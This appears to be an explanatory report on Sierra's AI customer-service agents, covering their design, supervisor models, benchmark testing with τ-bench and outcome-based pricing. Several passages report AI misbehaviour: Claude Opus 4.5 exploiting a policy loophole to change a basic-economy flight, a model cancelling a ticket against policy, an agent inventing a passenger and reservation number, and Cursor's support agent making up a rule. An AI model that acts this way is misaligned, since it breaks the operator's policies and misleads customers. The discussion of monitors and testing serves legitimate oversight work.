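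A fifth reason is that Sierra can move its requests to equivalent models from another supplier if one supplier's service slows down or fails. For phone calls, it can also send one request to several suppliers at once and use the first valid answer, though the extra requests add to the cost of each conversation. Retailers need this backup most around Black Friday, when a single supplier may not have enough capacity for all the calls.

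Sierra combines models for transcription, for example. Donner reports that Reneau-Wedeen described a model that was the best at transcribing strong accents from northern England but also invented words during silence more often than any other. If a caller goes quiet to look for an order number, such a model might produce a sentence the caller never said, and the agent would answer it. According to ZenML, Sierra runs a second model at the same time, and the agent ignores the first model's transcript whenever the second detects silence.

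Sierra needs similar combinations for some of the roughly 60 languages it supports. In Hungarian, even the best single transcription service gets about one word in five wrong. The case for using several models is strong for transcription because the errors are measurable and suppliers have different weaknesses. The argument about reasoning, speed and tone is more likely to become outdated, since one future model could be good enough at all three.

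Sierra normally builds one agent per brand, which is a separate choice from how many models it uses. Some companies have one agent work out what a customer wants and another carry it out. Sierra avoids this split because the second agent would lack what the first one learned, and a customer might have to explain again that the sandals are a birthday present for Saturday. Engineers at Atlassian, which makes the project-management software Jira, came to a similar conclusion. They had divided work among specialist agents because older models struggled with long contexts and many tools, but later found that newer models worked better with the context and tools together in one agent.

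### What the supervisors check

Sierra assigns each agent several supervisors, which are AI models that check another model's work. One checks what the customer writes or says for attempts to manipulate the agent, including attempts spread over several messages. Others check the agent's actions and replies for harmful language or breaches of the client's policy.

Bavor reasoned that language models are better at finding errors in their output than at avoiding them. Sierra no longer promises that its agents will obey perfectly, and aims to keep errors below a known rate, because even very rare errors add up. If an agent made something up in one of every 10,000 conversations, about 100 of Guardian's million calls a year would contain made-up information. How much supervisors lower that number depends partly on whether they miss the same mistakes as the agent.

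When a supervisor finds a problem, it can guide the agent away from the subject, pass the conversation to a person or end it. For example, if a customer mentions a competitor's sandals, the supervisor only needs to guide the agent away from the subject. Other supervisors look for sensitive situations that the client's instructions don't cover. After each turn, a quick check flags possible faults and a slower model examines them.

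Supervision and speed conflict on the phone, because an agent that starts speaking before it has finished composing its reply cannot have checked the whole reply first. Sierra's supervisors may only observe or, on high-risk topics, intercept, so on lower-risk topics the customer could hear some mistakes before a supervisor catches them. The agent can correct itself in the next sentence, which is fine for a wrong shoe size but less so for a wrong insurance limit. Clients therefore need to decide which topics justify a longer pause before the agent speaks.

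### Voice-to-voice models

A typical phone agent turns speech into text, writes an answer and turns that answer back into speech. A voice-to-voice model takes in audio and produces audio directly. It can respond to a hesitant or angry tone that a transcript would lose, and it avoids some of the delay between steps.

In 2025, ZenML reported that such models made things up too often for Sierra's larger clients. By May 2026, some Sierra agents were using them with real customers, but only for simpler tasks. According to ZenML, the models worked reliably mainly in English, cost nearly ten times as much as the text-based method, and were less dependable at following complicated instructions or using a client's systems. Sierra's team expected them to handle no more than half of its traffic for at least another 18 to 24 months, until late 2027 or 2028.

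Engineers at DevRev, a business-software company, have found the same difficulty. Their *Experiments with voice* describes AI conversations in a web browser as largely solved, but not phone calls in which the agent has to make important changes to a database. The engineers tried voice-to-voice models first because the delays between separate steps made it hard to begin a reply within their target of half a second.

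The forecast may be too cautious. ZenML reports that the best voice agents completed 67% of tasks on Sierra's own test with realistic audio in April 2026, up from 30% in August 2025. In October 2026, the payments company Block presented Dessa, which can listen and speak at the same time. PYMNTS's *Block’s Dessa Fixes the Conversation, Not the Checkout* (2026) says Dessa reduces the delay, but lists accurate orders and proof of identity among the remaining obstacles to buying by voice. Even a voice agent that speaks perfectly needs text or code to request an exchange from the shop's order system, so Sierra would keep some of its present design.

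### Memory and card payments

In 2025 Sierra introduced memory, which lets an agent save details about a customer and look them up the next time that customer makes contact. Sierra's *Introducing Agent Data Platform* describes combining past chats, emails and calls with a client's purchase and billing records. The agent can save details the client has asked for, such as a birthday, or details that seem useful, such as a preference for aisle seats. One customer's memories are about a thousand times smaller than a company's help pages, so finding the right one is fairly easy.

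The harder problem is knowing who is calling. An agent can safely thank someone for calling again, but it shouldn't mention a medical appointment to someone else using the family phone. Clients therefore decide how sensitive each kind of memory is and how much proof of identity the agent needs before using it. Memory matters even more for Horizon. Sierra's *The next Horizon in agents* gives the example of booking a patient with a specialist, which can take dozens of calls and texts to the patient and two doctors' offices.

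When customers pay by card, Sierra keeps their details away from the language models. Any business that handles card numbers has to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. The payment processor Stripe counts more than 300 security controls that may apply to a company that handles the numbers directly. Ordinary AI agents are a poor fit for these rules because they keep logs and pass text among several systems.

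Sierra's *An industry first* explains how its agents take card payments without receiving the full card number. The agent leaves the conversation when it is time to pay, and the customer types the number on the phone's keypad or, in a chat, into a secure form. The number goes through separate infrastructure to the client's own payment processor. During the payment, the customer hears fixed prompts not written by a language model. The agent returns a few seconds later and receives only the card's last four digits and whether the payment succeeded. According to ZenML, outside model suppliers never receive the card number because none of them has the right certification.

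A shop that uses Stripe could presumably keep using it, because Sierra says clients don't need to change processors, though the payments announcement doesn't mention Stripe. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) lists Sierra and Stripe among eight companies developing common rules for how customers' own AI assistants deal with businesses.

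### Building an agent without Sierra

A company with good engineers could build a simple text agent directly on a frontier model. The model can interpret customers' requests, read policies and use the company's systems. The company would still have to build the access controls, tests, supervisors, records of each decision and a way to approve changes. For phone calls, it would also need transcription, speech generation and fast turn-taking in every language its customers speak.

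Few of these methods are secret. Webex and Cresta have published their approaches to reducing delay, and Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025) explains where the delays arise. LiveKit's *Handling payments with PCI compliance* shows companies that build their own voice agents how to keep card numbers out of the conversation. A company could therefore build most of an agent like Sierra's from commercially available parts.

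Making the parts work together, and keeping them working as models change, is harder. Neil Zeghidour, who runs the voice AI company Gradium, argues in PYMNTS's *Gradium CEO Says Voice AI Must Understand, Not Just Transcribe the Words* (2026) that companies underestimate how hard it is to build voice AI themselves. He has an interest in saying so, but Sierra's experience is consistent with his claim. When Sierra's teams try to replace a model, they often find that their tests were too weak to show whether the new one is as good. Sierra can spread the cost of that work over hundreds of clients, whereas a company with one agent has to pay for all of it.

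Sierra built Pinecone, an assistant for its own employees, on other companies' agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It added a gateway that connects Pinecone to 37 systems and gives it only the access that each employee already has. Sierra says it benefits from the frequent improvements to both products. This is some evidence for building directly on a frontier company's tools, though an employee can wait a minute for an answer and is better placed than a customer on the phone to notice a mistake.

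Better models will probably make part of Sierra's platform unnecessary. Its early software showed a model only the information needed for the next step, but newer models can handle much more at once. Sierra expects some of the separate tasks inside its agents to become unnecessary as models improve. A good voice-to-voice model could replace much of the work on handling speech and reducing delay. Ghostwriter resembles general coding agents, and Sierra credits Codex and Claude Code with inspiring it. ZenML says few companies charge by outcome partly because their products are becoming more like what customers could build by buying model access directly.

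Even with better models, Sierra's agents will still need a payment certificate, guaranteed spare capacity on Black Friday and rules on which employee may approve a refund. Sierra's lasting advantages may therefore lie in fairly ordinary software and in experience with large organisations. The largest banks are the clients with the most calls to offer Sierra, but these advantages are worth less to them than to a mid-sized retailer because they already have engineers, security teams and certified payment systems.

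Sierra also argues that the memory of a client's customers becomes more valuable with every conversation. It promises that clients own this memory, and its *Context Engine* says they can export it. This makes buying from Sierra less risky because clients can leave more easily. Journeys may be harder to move because they run on Sierra's own software, but they are written in plain language, so another company's coding agent could probably translate them.

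## How to test whether the agents are reliable

A company choosing between Sierra's agent, a competitor's and one it builds itself needs to know how often each would handle a request correctly. Sierra publishes a test of this called τ-bench (tau-bench), which AI companies and outside researchers use to compare language models. The published scores are for models given simple instructions, without the supervisors and other software that Sierra adds. They show roughly what a company could get by building directly on a model, and a Sierra agent might do better.

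### How τ-bench scores a conversation

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents at two invented companies, an online shop and an airline. The airline has a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets a written policy and tools, which are commands for looking up or changing data, such as one that cancels a reservation. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

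In one of the shop tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so the agent can't do both. If so, the customer wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The only correct result is therefore to return the bottle for $54.04, because the exchange would save only $41.64.

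When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the correct version and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The agent scores 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise, so an agent that returns the bottle but misstates the other saving scores 0. This method is fast and leaves no room for graders to disagree, but it misses some mistakes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass even if it returned the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy.

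### The basic economy ticket

Some tasks test whether the agent refuses requests that break policy. For example, the airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights. When a customer with such a ticket asks for an earlier flight, the agent should look up the reservation, notice the fare type and refuse. It may suggest cancelling and rebooking if the policy allows that. If the customer decides to do nothing, the database should be unchanged at the end. An agent that changes the flight fails the task even if the customer is satisfied.

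OpenRouter gives developers access to many suppliers' models, and its results page, *τ²-Bench*, points out that an agent that refuses every request would also pass this task. The page also shows how unpredictable a weak model can be. GPT-4o mini correctly refused a forbidden cancellation in one run, but in another run of the same task it cancelled the ticket and promised a $208 refund.

Claude Opus 4.5 got around the rule by upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flight. The policy let basic economy passengers upgrade to a higher class, and let passengers in higher classes change their flights. Anthropic calls this "policy loophole discovery" in its report on the model. The test counted the solution as a failure because the expected response was a refusal, according to a passage from the report that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*.

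The airline might not have minded, since the customer pays for the upgrade. But the agent could also move the customer back to basic economy afterwards, which would make the rule pointless. Anthropic found that the model stopped doing this when the policy explicitly stated that its purpose was to prevent changes by any route. Sierra's clients need to write their rules with the same care, because a capable agent may find gaps that employees have never used.

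### Getting it right every time

A large company gets the same request thousands of times, so its agent has to succeed repeatedly. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent tries. If the agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k tries in which every try succeeded. For example, if an agent succeeds in six of eight tries, both tries succeeded in 15 of the 28 possible pairs, and its estimated pass^2 on that task is 54%. Squaring its 75% success rate would give 56%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average.

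If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding twice in a row is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. An agent with a 99% chance of success would have about a 92% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

An average of 90% can also come from an agent that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth. Its pass^8 is 90%. Real agents are somewhere in between. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 experiments, succeeded at 61% of the shop tasks on one try and at just under 25% on all eight tries. If every task had been equally hard, its success rate on all eight would have been 2%.

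It helps a buyer to know whether an agent's failures are concentrated in certain kinds of request or spread evenly over all of them. If they are concentrated, the buyer can find them before launch and send those requests to people. Evenly spread failures are harder to avoid.

### From text to phones and bank policies

Even GPT-4o failed most of the airline tasks in 2024, scoring 35%. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy, GPT-4o's score fell only from 61% to 57% on the shop tasks but from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks. The model was handling the shop tasks mostly by common sense, which works for ordinary returns but not for baggage allowances that depend on the passenger's membership and cabin.

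*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds support tasks for a telephone company in which the customer, as well as the agent, has tools. For example, a customer with no mobile data may need to turn off airplane mode, which the agent can't do for them. Models scored about 20 percentage points lower when they had to guide a customer than when they could use both sets of tools themselves. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%.

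The best models now do much better on all three kinds of task. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the English tests, which the researchers ran while preparing a Japanese version. The table gives some of their results after they corrected a scoring error.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Telephone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
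| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.3% | 85.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.7% | 50.9% | 52.0% |

These tests still separate a very small model, such as Qwen3.5-4B, from the rest, but they no longer rank the best models reliably. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b beat GPT-5.6 Sol in two of the three columns. In OpenRouter's airline results from November 2026, GPT-5.1, then about a year old, came first with 80%, and the top 39 entries were within five points of one another. The airline test has only 50 tasks, so each is worth two points, and many models' scores vary by two or three points from run to run.

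That is awkward for Sierra, because it means a company can choose among many models, some of them cheap, for simple text requests. Sierra has a stronger case where requests depend on long documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses an imaginary bank with 698 documents. An average task requires information from about 19 of them and between nine and ten commands. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules and the card's history require the agent to cancel it.

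The best model passed 25.5% of these tasks in March 2026. Giving models the necessary documents raised the best score to only about 40%, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. Some months later, Sierra's *τ-knowledge* ranked GPT-5.5 first, with 37.4% of tasks passed on one try and 20.6% passed on all four tries. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reports higher scores in its *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, about twice the best score in March, and Grok 4.6 follows with 50.7%, so both still fail almost half the tasks.

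Agents can fail in more ways on phone calls. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice-to-voice models on the same tasks with accents, background noise and interruptions. The models completed 26% to 38% of the tasks, compared with 85% for the best text model. Mishearing a letter in a name or email address often prevented the agent from identifying the caller, which left it unable to do anything else. By April, the best voice score had risen to 67%.

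*τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva et al., 2026) extended the test to six languages in September. Grok's voice model averaged 75%, while the two GPT and two Gemini versions scored between 36% and 56%, so the voice test still clearly separates models. Results were much worse in Korean and Mandarin. Agents often entered a caller's family name as the first name, and the four GPT and Gemini versions found the right customer in only 26% to 56% of Korean calls, compared with 81% to 85% of English ones. Grok's calls also averaged nearly 25 minutes, about twice as long as the others', which many real callers would not tolerate.

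We can learn little from these results about Sierra's own phone agents, most of which turn speech into text first. *μ-Bench*, by Echavia, Satuluri and colleagues, compared five services for that step in five languages. It counted errors that change the meaning, such as a wrong digit, separately from harmless ones, such as a missing "uh". Google's service was the most accurate but among the slowest, and Deepgram's was nearly eight times faster but less accurate outside English. Sierra's post describes the recordings as real customer service calls. Sierra's *Dataset Card for μ-Bench* specifies that people followed scripts when they called an AI banking agent from their own phones.

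### Faults in the tests and repairs

Some tasks could be passed only by luck. For example, if a customer has several payment cards and the instructions don't specify which to use, the agent has to guess which one will be marked correct. Sierra repaired many such tasks in March 2026. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* credits an audit by Amazon and corrections from others, including Anthropic. Yano and colleagues still found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. After they fixed and translated six of the airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on those six rose from 28% to 78%.

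Yano and colleagues also found that the test could give a bad model a high score. When a model gave no answer, the test treated this as a technical fault, retried up to three times, and then left the conversation out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B gave empty answers in half of its airline conversations but still scored 93%, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting such conversations as failures lowered its score to 29% but had little effect on strong models' scores.

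The repairs make it hard to measure progress since 2024, because old and new scores come from different versions of the test. In Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, which used the original tasks, Claude Opus 4 scored 44% in 2025. Better models and better tasks both account for part of the gap between that score and today's 80% or more. Because the tasks are public, models may also have seen them in training. OpenRouter thinks prior exposure matters less here than in a quiz, because the agent still has to carry out each step correctly.

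A more basic problem is that simulated customers don't behave like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers volunteered more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) worked with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and found that simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

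Researchers can at least check whether a simulated customer follows its instructions. Barres and colleagues limited what the customer could do in the telephone company tasks, and found that it made errors in 16% of conversations, compared with 40% in the shop tasks. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the customer separately from the agent, but it too measures how well the customer follows instructions, not how closely it resembles real people.

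Sierra also has an interest in low scores for models on their own, because it sells software that is supposed to make models reliable. But it publishes the tasks and the code, which is how outsiders found the faults. A bigger problem for buyers is that these results don't include Sierra's own agents. A buyer could reasonably ask Sierra to run one of its agents on the banking tasks, and then the agent's underlying model on its own, to show how much the software adds.

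### Can a supervisor turn 90% into 99%?

Sierra's *Meet the AI agent engineer* describes a hypothetical agent that is right 90% of the time and a supervisor that checks and revises its answers with 90% accuracy. Sierra calculates that together they could reach 99%. In 100 answers, the agent would make ten mistakes and the supervisor would correct nine of them, leaving one.

Sierra calls this a simplified example, and it leaves out a lot. It assumes that the supervisor catches nine in ten of the agent's own mistakes, that every correction is right, and that the supervisor never spoils a good answer. The final accuracy is:

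a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × d × r

Here a is the agent's accuracy, s is the share of correct answers that the supervisor spoils, d is the share of mistakes it catches, and r is the share of caught mistakes it corrects. The table shows the result for an agent with 90% accuracy.

| Supervisor | Mistakes corrected per 100 answers | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra's example | 9 | 0 | 99% |
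| Catches only half the mistakes | 5 | 0 | 95% |
| Catches nine, but corrects only six of them properly | 6 | 0 | 96% |
| Corrects nine, but spoils a tenth of the right answers | 9 | 9 | 90% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90% |

The last supervisor is useless but still "90% accurate", because 90% of the answers it approves are right. A single accuracy figure therefore can't show how much a supervisor helps.

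The supervisor is also likely to make some of the same mistakes as the agent. If a transcript contains the wrong order number, both models read the wrong number. If the policy is ambiguous, both may misunderstand it. Sierra uses different models for different supervisors, which should help when the agent reasons badly but not when the agent and supervisor start from the same wrong information.

A supervisor can avoid spoiling good answers by passing doubtful cases to people. With the same rate of false alarms, it would hand over nine in every 100 conversations unnecessarily, and Sierra usually earns its fee only when the agent resolves the problem itself. When Bavor discussed made-up answers on stage in December 2024, he was more cautious than the example, saying "there's no silver bullet", according to Axios' *These tech executives want to support AI agents with more AI*.

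A buyer could test the supervisors on several hundred old conversations, including some with known mistakes, and count how many mistakes they catch and how many good answers they flag.

### Testing before launch

The most useful test for a buyer uses its own customers' requests. The sandal shop could take 100 past calls and write down what its records should have looked like after each one. Perhaps 60 are ordinary returns, 25 are requests the agent should refuse, and 15 should go to a person. The shop should report the results for each group separately, because an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the requests it should refuse.

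Running each request eight times would show which ones fail occasionally and which fail every time. A request that always fails probably points to a missing rule or a broken connection to the order system, which the shop can fix. Occasional failures are more worrying when the mistake is expensive, because an agent could succeed in a single demonstration and still fail on the same request later.

Real people should make some of the calls, since simulated customers are too cooperative. Some callers should have the accents and languages of the shop's customers and call from noisy places, and some should try to trick the agent into giving them a refund.

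The shop can also make some mistakes impossible. In τ-bench, the software behind the tools enforces some rules, for example by rejecting a payment card that isn't in the customer's profile, and leaves others, such as baggage allowances, to the agent. A real company should put as many rules as it can into ordinary software, starting with those that involve money. If the agent handles 10,000 returns a month, wrongly approves one in 200, and can't refund more than $100 without a person's approval, the mistakes cost at most $5,000 a month.

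The safest way to start is to give the agent a small share of the calls about one kind of request while employees handle the rest. Employees also make mistakes, so the shop needs to compare their results with the agent's to see whether the agent makes more mistakes or costlier ones.

### Finding failures after launch

Some failures are immediately obvious, but others please the customer and can go unnoticed for months. OpenRouter's examples from the airline test include both kinds. The last two columns of the table suggest how a real company might find such failures.

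| What the agent did | How the failure would show | Check that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled a ticket against the rules and promised a refund | The customer is happy and doesn't complain | Comparing every cancellation with the policy |
| Made five correct changes but reported savings of $14,965 instead of $23,553 | The customer notices a different sum on a statement | Recalculating sums before the agent gives them |
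| Repeated a rejected booking dozens of times | The conversation goes on far too long | An alarm after a few identical errors |
| Tried to change a reservation using an invented reservation number and an invented passenger, "John Doe" | The reservation system rejects the change, if the airline is lucky | Accepting only names and reservation numbers from the customer or the records |

Sierra's automatic monitors check every conversation, but they miss some mistakes, so employees should also read a random sample of the conversations that the monitors did not flag. Suppose they read 300 of a year's million unflagged conversations and find serious mistakes in three. The best estimate is then that 1% of the unflagged conversations, or about 10,000 a year, contain a serious mistake. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be anywhere from about 2,000 to 29,000.

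Very rare mistakes are even harder to measure. To be 95% confident that an agent makes something up in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, employees would have to read about 30,000 random conversations without finding one where it did. Few companies will do that, so for the most dangerous mistakes, limiting what the agent can do makes more sense than trying to prove that it almost never makes them.

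If customers who spoke to the agent call again within a week, the agent probably didn't solve their problem. The company should compare repeat calls, complaints and reversed refunds by language and type of request, because a good average could hide a specific failure, such as rarely recognising Korean names.

### Who pays for a mistake

The best-known ruling on a customer service agent's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. A tribunal in British Columbia ruled that Air Canada still owed the money, Axios reported.

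The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. That reasoning would apply to almost any company, although a small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada had to pay only about C$812, including interest and fees, but an agent can repeat the same mistake with many customers. If it gave 10,000 customers the same wrong answer and each lost C$650, about as much as Moffatt lost, the company could owe C$6.5 million.

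An agent's mistakes can lose a company money even if nobody sues. In April 2025, the programming tool Cursor kept logging users out, and its AI support agent told them this was because their subscription covered only one device. The agent had made up the rule. Users shared the answer online, and some cancelled their subscriptions. One of Cursor's founders had to apologise and correct the answer.

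Suppliers can face lawsuits of their own. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called companies including Verizon and Hulu accused Google of illegally listening in through the AI software it supplied for those calls. A federal judge in California let the case go ahead, partly because Google could use the calls for its own purposes. The case concerns privacy, not wrong answers, and the judge had not decided whether Google broke the law. It matters to Sierra because its agents handle callers' conversations for hundreds of companies. A buyer should settle in the contract what Sierra may do with the recordings, and who pays if an agent promises a customer something the company never offered.

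## How outcomes are priced and what they cost to deliver

Sierra charges mainly by outcome, so its income depends on how each contract defines success and how often the agent achieves it. Sierra publishes neither its prices nor its costs. Several competitors publish their prices, and executives at one of them, Fin (formerly Intercom), have described what its agent cost to run at launch and how that cost changed.

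### Seats, usage and outcomes

Companies have usually bought business software by the seat, paying a fixed fee for each employee with access, including those who never use it. Suppliers of computing power, such as Amazon, instead charge for usage, whether or not it helps the client. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* argues that charging by outcome wastes less of the client's money than either, because the client pays only for results such as a resolved problem or a subscriber who decides to stay.

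Salesforce sells its Agentforce AI agents in all these ways, according to its price list, *Agentforce Pricing*. Unlimited AI use for one employee costs $125 a month. An agent that talks to customers costs $0.10 per action or $2 per conversation. A ready-made version called Help Agent costs $2 per resolution, a customer's problem that counts as settled without a human taking over.

Suppose the sandal shop gets 10,000 questions a month about where an order is, and the agent resolves 60% of them. In Salesforce's example, such a question takes two actions, identifying the customer and looking up the order. The shop would pay $2,000 a month by action, $20,000 by conversation or $12,000 by resolution. If it paid by resolution, it wouldn't pay for failures, but it would pay six times as much as it would by action. Paying by resolution would be cheaper than paying by action only if the agent resolved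 fewer than one question in ten. However, Help Agent needs less setup, and its price includes data queries that Salesforce otherwise charges for separately.

Sierra objects to per-seat pricing mainly because it gives the supplier a reason to hold its agents back. If an agent works so well that a buyer needs half as many employees, a supplier that charges by the seat loses half of that income. Sierra advises buyers to ask such suppliers how much their seat bill will shrink. Sierra sells no seats, so it doesn't have this conflict. But it usually earns nothing when a call goes to a person, so it gains if its agent keeps trying with a customer who should already be talking to an employee.

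### When Sierra can charge for an outcome

Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) gives two conditions for charging by outcome. The software must do the work on its own, and the buyer and seller must both be able to credit the result to it. Sierra takes the idea from Madhavan Ramanujam's book *Charging for Intelligence*, which recommends a way of charging depending on which of these conditions are met.

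| | Result hard to credit to the software | Result easy to credit to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Software works alone | By usage (OpenAI's models, Amazon's computing) | By outcome (Sierra) |
| People do most of the work | By seat (traditional business software) | By seat, plus a charge for usage (the programming tool Cursor) |

A return meets both conditions. The agent handles it from start to finish, and nobody else could have entered it in the order records during that call. Credit is harder to assign for some of the more valuable outcomes Sierra wants to sell, such as keeping a subscriber.

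Suppose 100 subscribers call a company to cancel. Thirty stay if employees take the calls, and 45 stay if Sierra's AI agent does. If the contract pays Sierra $10 for each subscriber who stays, the company owes $450. But 30 would have stayed anyway, so the company is paying $30 for each of the 15 extra subscribers. That may still be a good deal, but to find out, the company has to keep sending some of these calls to employees for comparison, and the fee gives Sierra no reason to encourage that.

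Sierra makes exceptions to outcome pricing. An agent that only greets callers and routes them to the right department doesn't resolve anything itself, so Sierra may charge for each conversation instead. Some contracts combine the two methods. Sierra also acknowledges that some outcomes are much harder than others. Answering a quick question counts as one resolution, as does solving a problem that would otherwise take a 20-minute call with a technical specialist. A single price for both would be too high for the question or too low for the technical problem.

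Sierra's chief executive, Bret Taylor, told The Verge in 2025, "If the AI agent has to transfer to a real person, it's free," as Morgan quotes him in *Is Bret Taylor’s Sierra Showing Salesforce How to Sell AI Agents?* Sierra's written terms waive the charge only "in most cases". Morgan asks what happens when an agent completes 90% of a task before handing it over. Such an agent might have saved an employee several minutes by confirming the caller's identity and collecting all the details. Fin charges its full price for a handover that the client planned as part of a procedure, while Zendesk, another customer service company, doesn't charge when a person has to finish the job.

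### When silence counts as success

The sandal shop can check its order records for a completed return, but many conversations leave no such record. If a customer asks how to clean the sandals, only that customer knows whether the answer helped, and many customers never say. Suppliers therefore count a conversation as a success if the customer doesn't reply within a certain time.

Suppose the agent gives the same answer to two customers. One finds it useful and closes the chat, and the other gives up and buys sandals elsewhere. Neither writes again, so under most suppliers' rules the shop pays for both. According to Fin's pricing page, the client pays $0.99 when a frustrated customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. The client doesn't pay if the agent notices the frustration and hands over the chat, or if the agent's last message was a question the customer didn't answer.

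*Pricing por resultado en IA* (Velasco, 2026) calls such a supplier a referee on the payroll, because the company that certifies the result also earns money from it. The table compares the rules and prices of four competitors that charge per resolution.

| Supplier | Price per resolution | When silence counts as a resolution | Does the client pay if a customer silently gives up? |
|---|---|---|---|
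| HubSpot | $0.50 | After 72 hours | Yes |
| Fin | $0.99 | After 24 hours | Yes, unless the customer later returns to the conversation |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2.00 | After a session of two hours by message or 10 minutes by voice | Yes |
| Zendesk | Not public | After 72 hours, if a language model agrees | Only if the model judges the request resolved |

Salesforce's pricing rule is hard to reconcile with its advertised promise, quoted in Martin's *Huge Agentforce Pricing Shift*, that there is no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy". Prasad Raje, a senior product executive at Salesforce, told Martin for the *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* that Salesforce charges $2 once there has been a real exchange and the session has expired, unless the customer has given negative feedback or asked for a person. Salesforce therefore still charges for a customer who leaves unhappy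 without doing either. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje said that Salesforce can't see why a customer leaves or what they do next.

A shorter wait can protect the client better if the charge can still be cancelled later. HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* says the company decides 72 hours after the visitor's last message whether to charge, and that a later complaint doesn't change the decision. Fin decides after 24 hours but cancels the charge if the customer ever returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. If the agent promises a refund within five days and it doesn't arrive, Fin's rule is better for the client, provided the customer returns to that conversation. Fin's page doesn't mention customers who phone or start a new chat instead.

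The rules on handovers contain similar traps. At HubSpot, an employee stepping in to rescue a conversation doesn't by itself prevent a charge, because only handovers triggered by the visitor count. At Fin, a client can have the agent collect details before it passes a customer on. If the customer asks for a person but stops replying before giving those details, the client still pays, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*.

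Zendesk has done the most to separate satisfied customers from those who gave up. Since May 2026, it has used a language model to assess, after 72 hours of silence, whether the agent met the request in each conversation. Zendesk charges for those where it did, which it calls verified resolutions, but not for the rest, which it calls contained resolutions. The assessment is based only on the text, so the model could approve a polite but wrong answer, and Zendesk still assesses its own work. But clients can see Zendesk's reasons for each classification and check some themselves.

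At the same time, Zendesk changed how it calculates the success rate it reports to clients. Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 conversations end in a verified resolution, 200 in a contained one and 300 in neither. Including contained resolutions raises the agent's rate from 50% to 70%, although the agent has not improved and the client's bill is the same. The shop should therefore calculate its costs from verified resolutions alone.

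Salesforce offers session counts and full transcripts when a client disputes a charge. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts that clients will still haggle over definitions. Sierra's large clients are better placed than most because they can negotiate the definition of a resolution before signing. The sandal shop might insist that a resolution doesn't count if the same customer contacts it again through any channel about the same order within a week. Sierra would probably want a higher price in return, because it would be paid for fewer conversations.

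### What a resolution sells for

Zendesk tells buyers to ask its sales staff for a price. Coworker's *Zendesk AI Pricing in 2026* (2026) uses customer reports and outside analyses to put the price at roughly $1.50 for clients that commit to a volume and $2.00 for those that don't. Pluno, another software company, gives the same figures, which may come from the same analyses. Sacra's *Decagon per-resolution outcome pricing* estimates that Sierra charges about $1.50 per resolution, without evidence from Sierra.

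By a rough calculation, Sacra's estimate seems at least possible. At $1.50 per resolution, Sierra would need about 267 million resolutions a year to bring in $400 million. That would take 267 clients with a million resolutions each, and Sierra has hundreds of clients, many of them very large. If clients pay for many loans, sales and other expensive outcomes, the average price could be higher and Sierra would need fewer resolutions.

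Published prices have fallen recently. In April 2026, HubSpot moved from $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. It said its agent resolved 65% of conversations, so the change cut the price of each resolution by about two-thirds, from about $1.54 to $0.50. Salesforce's Help Agent costs as much per resolution as its older agents cost per conversation. Salesforce reports that Agentforce resolves 70% of the inquiries on its own help site, and a client with the same resolution rate would pay 30% less under the new pricing.

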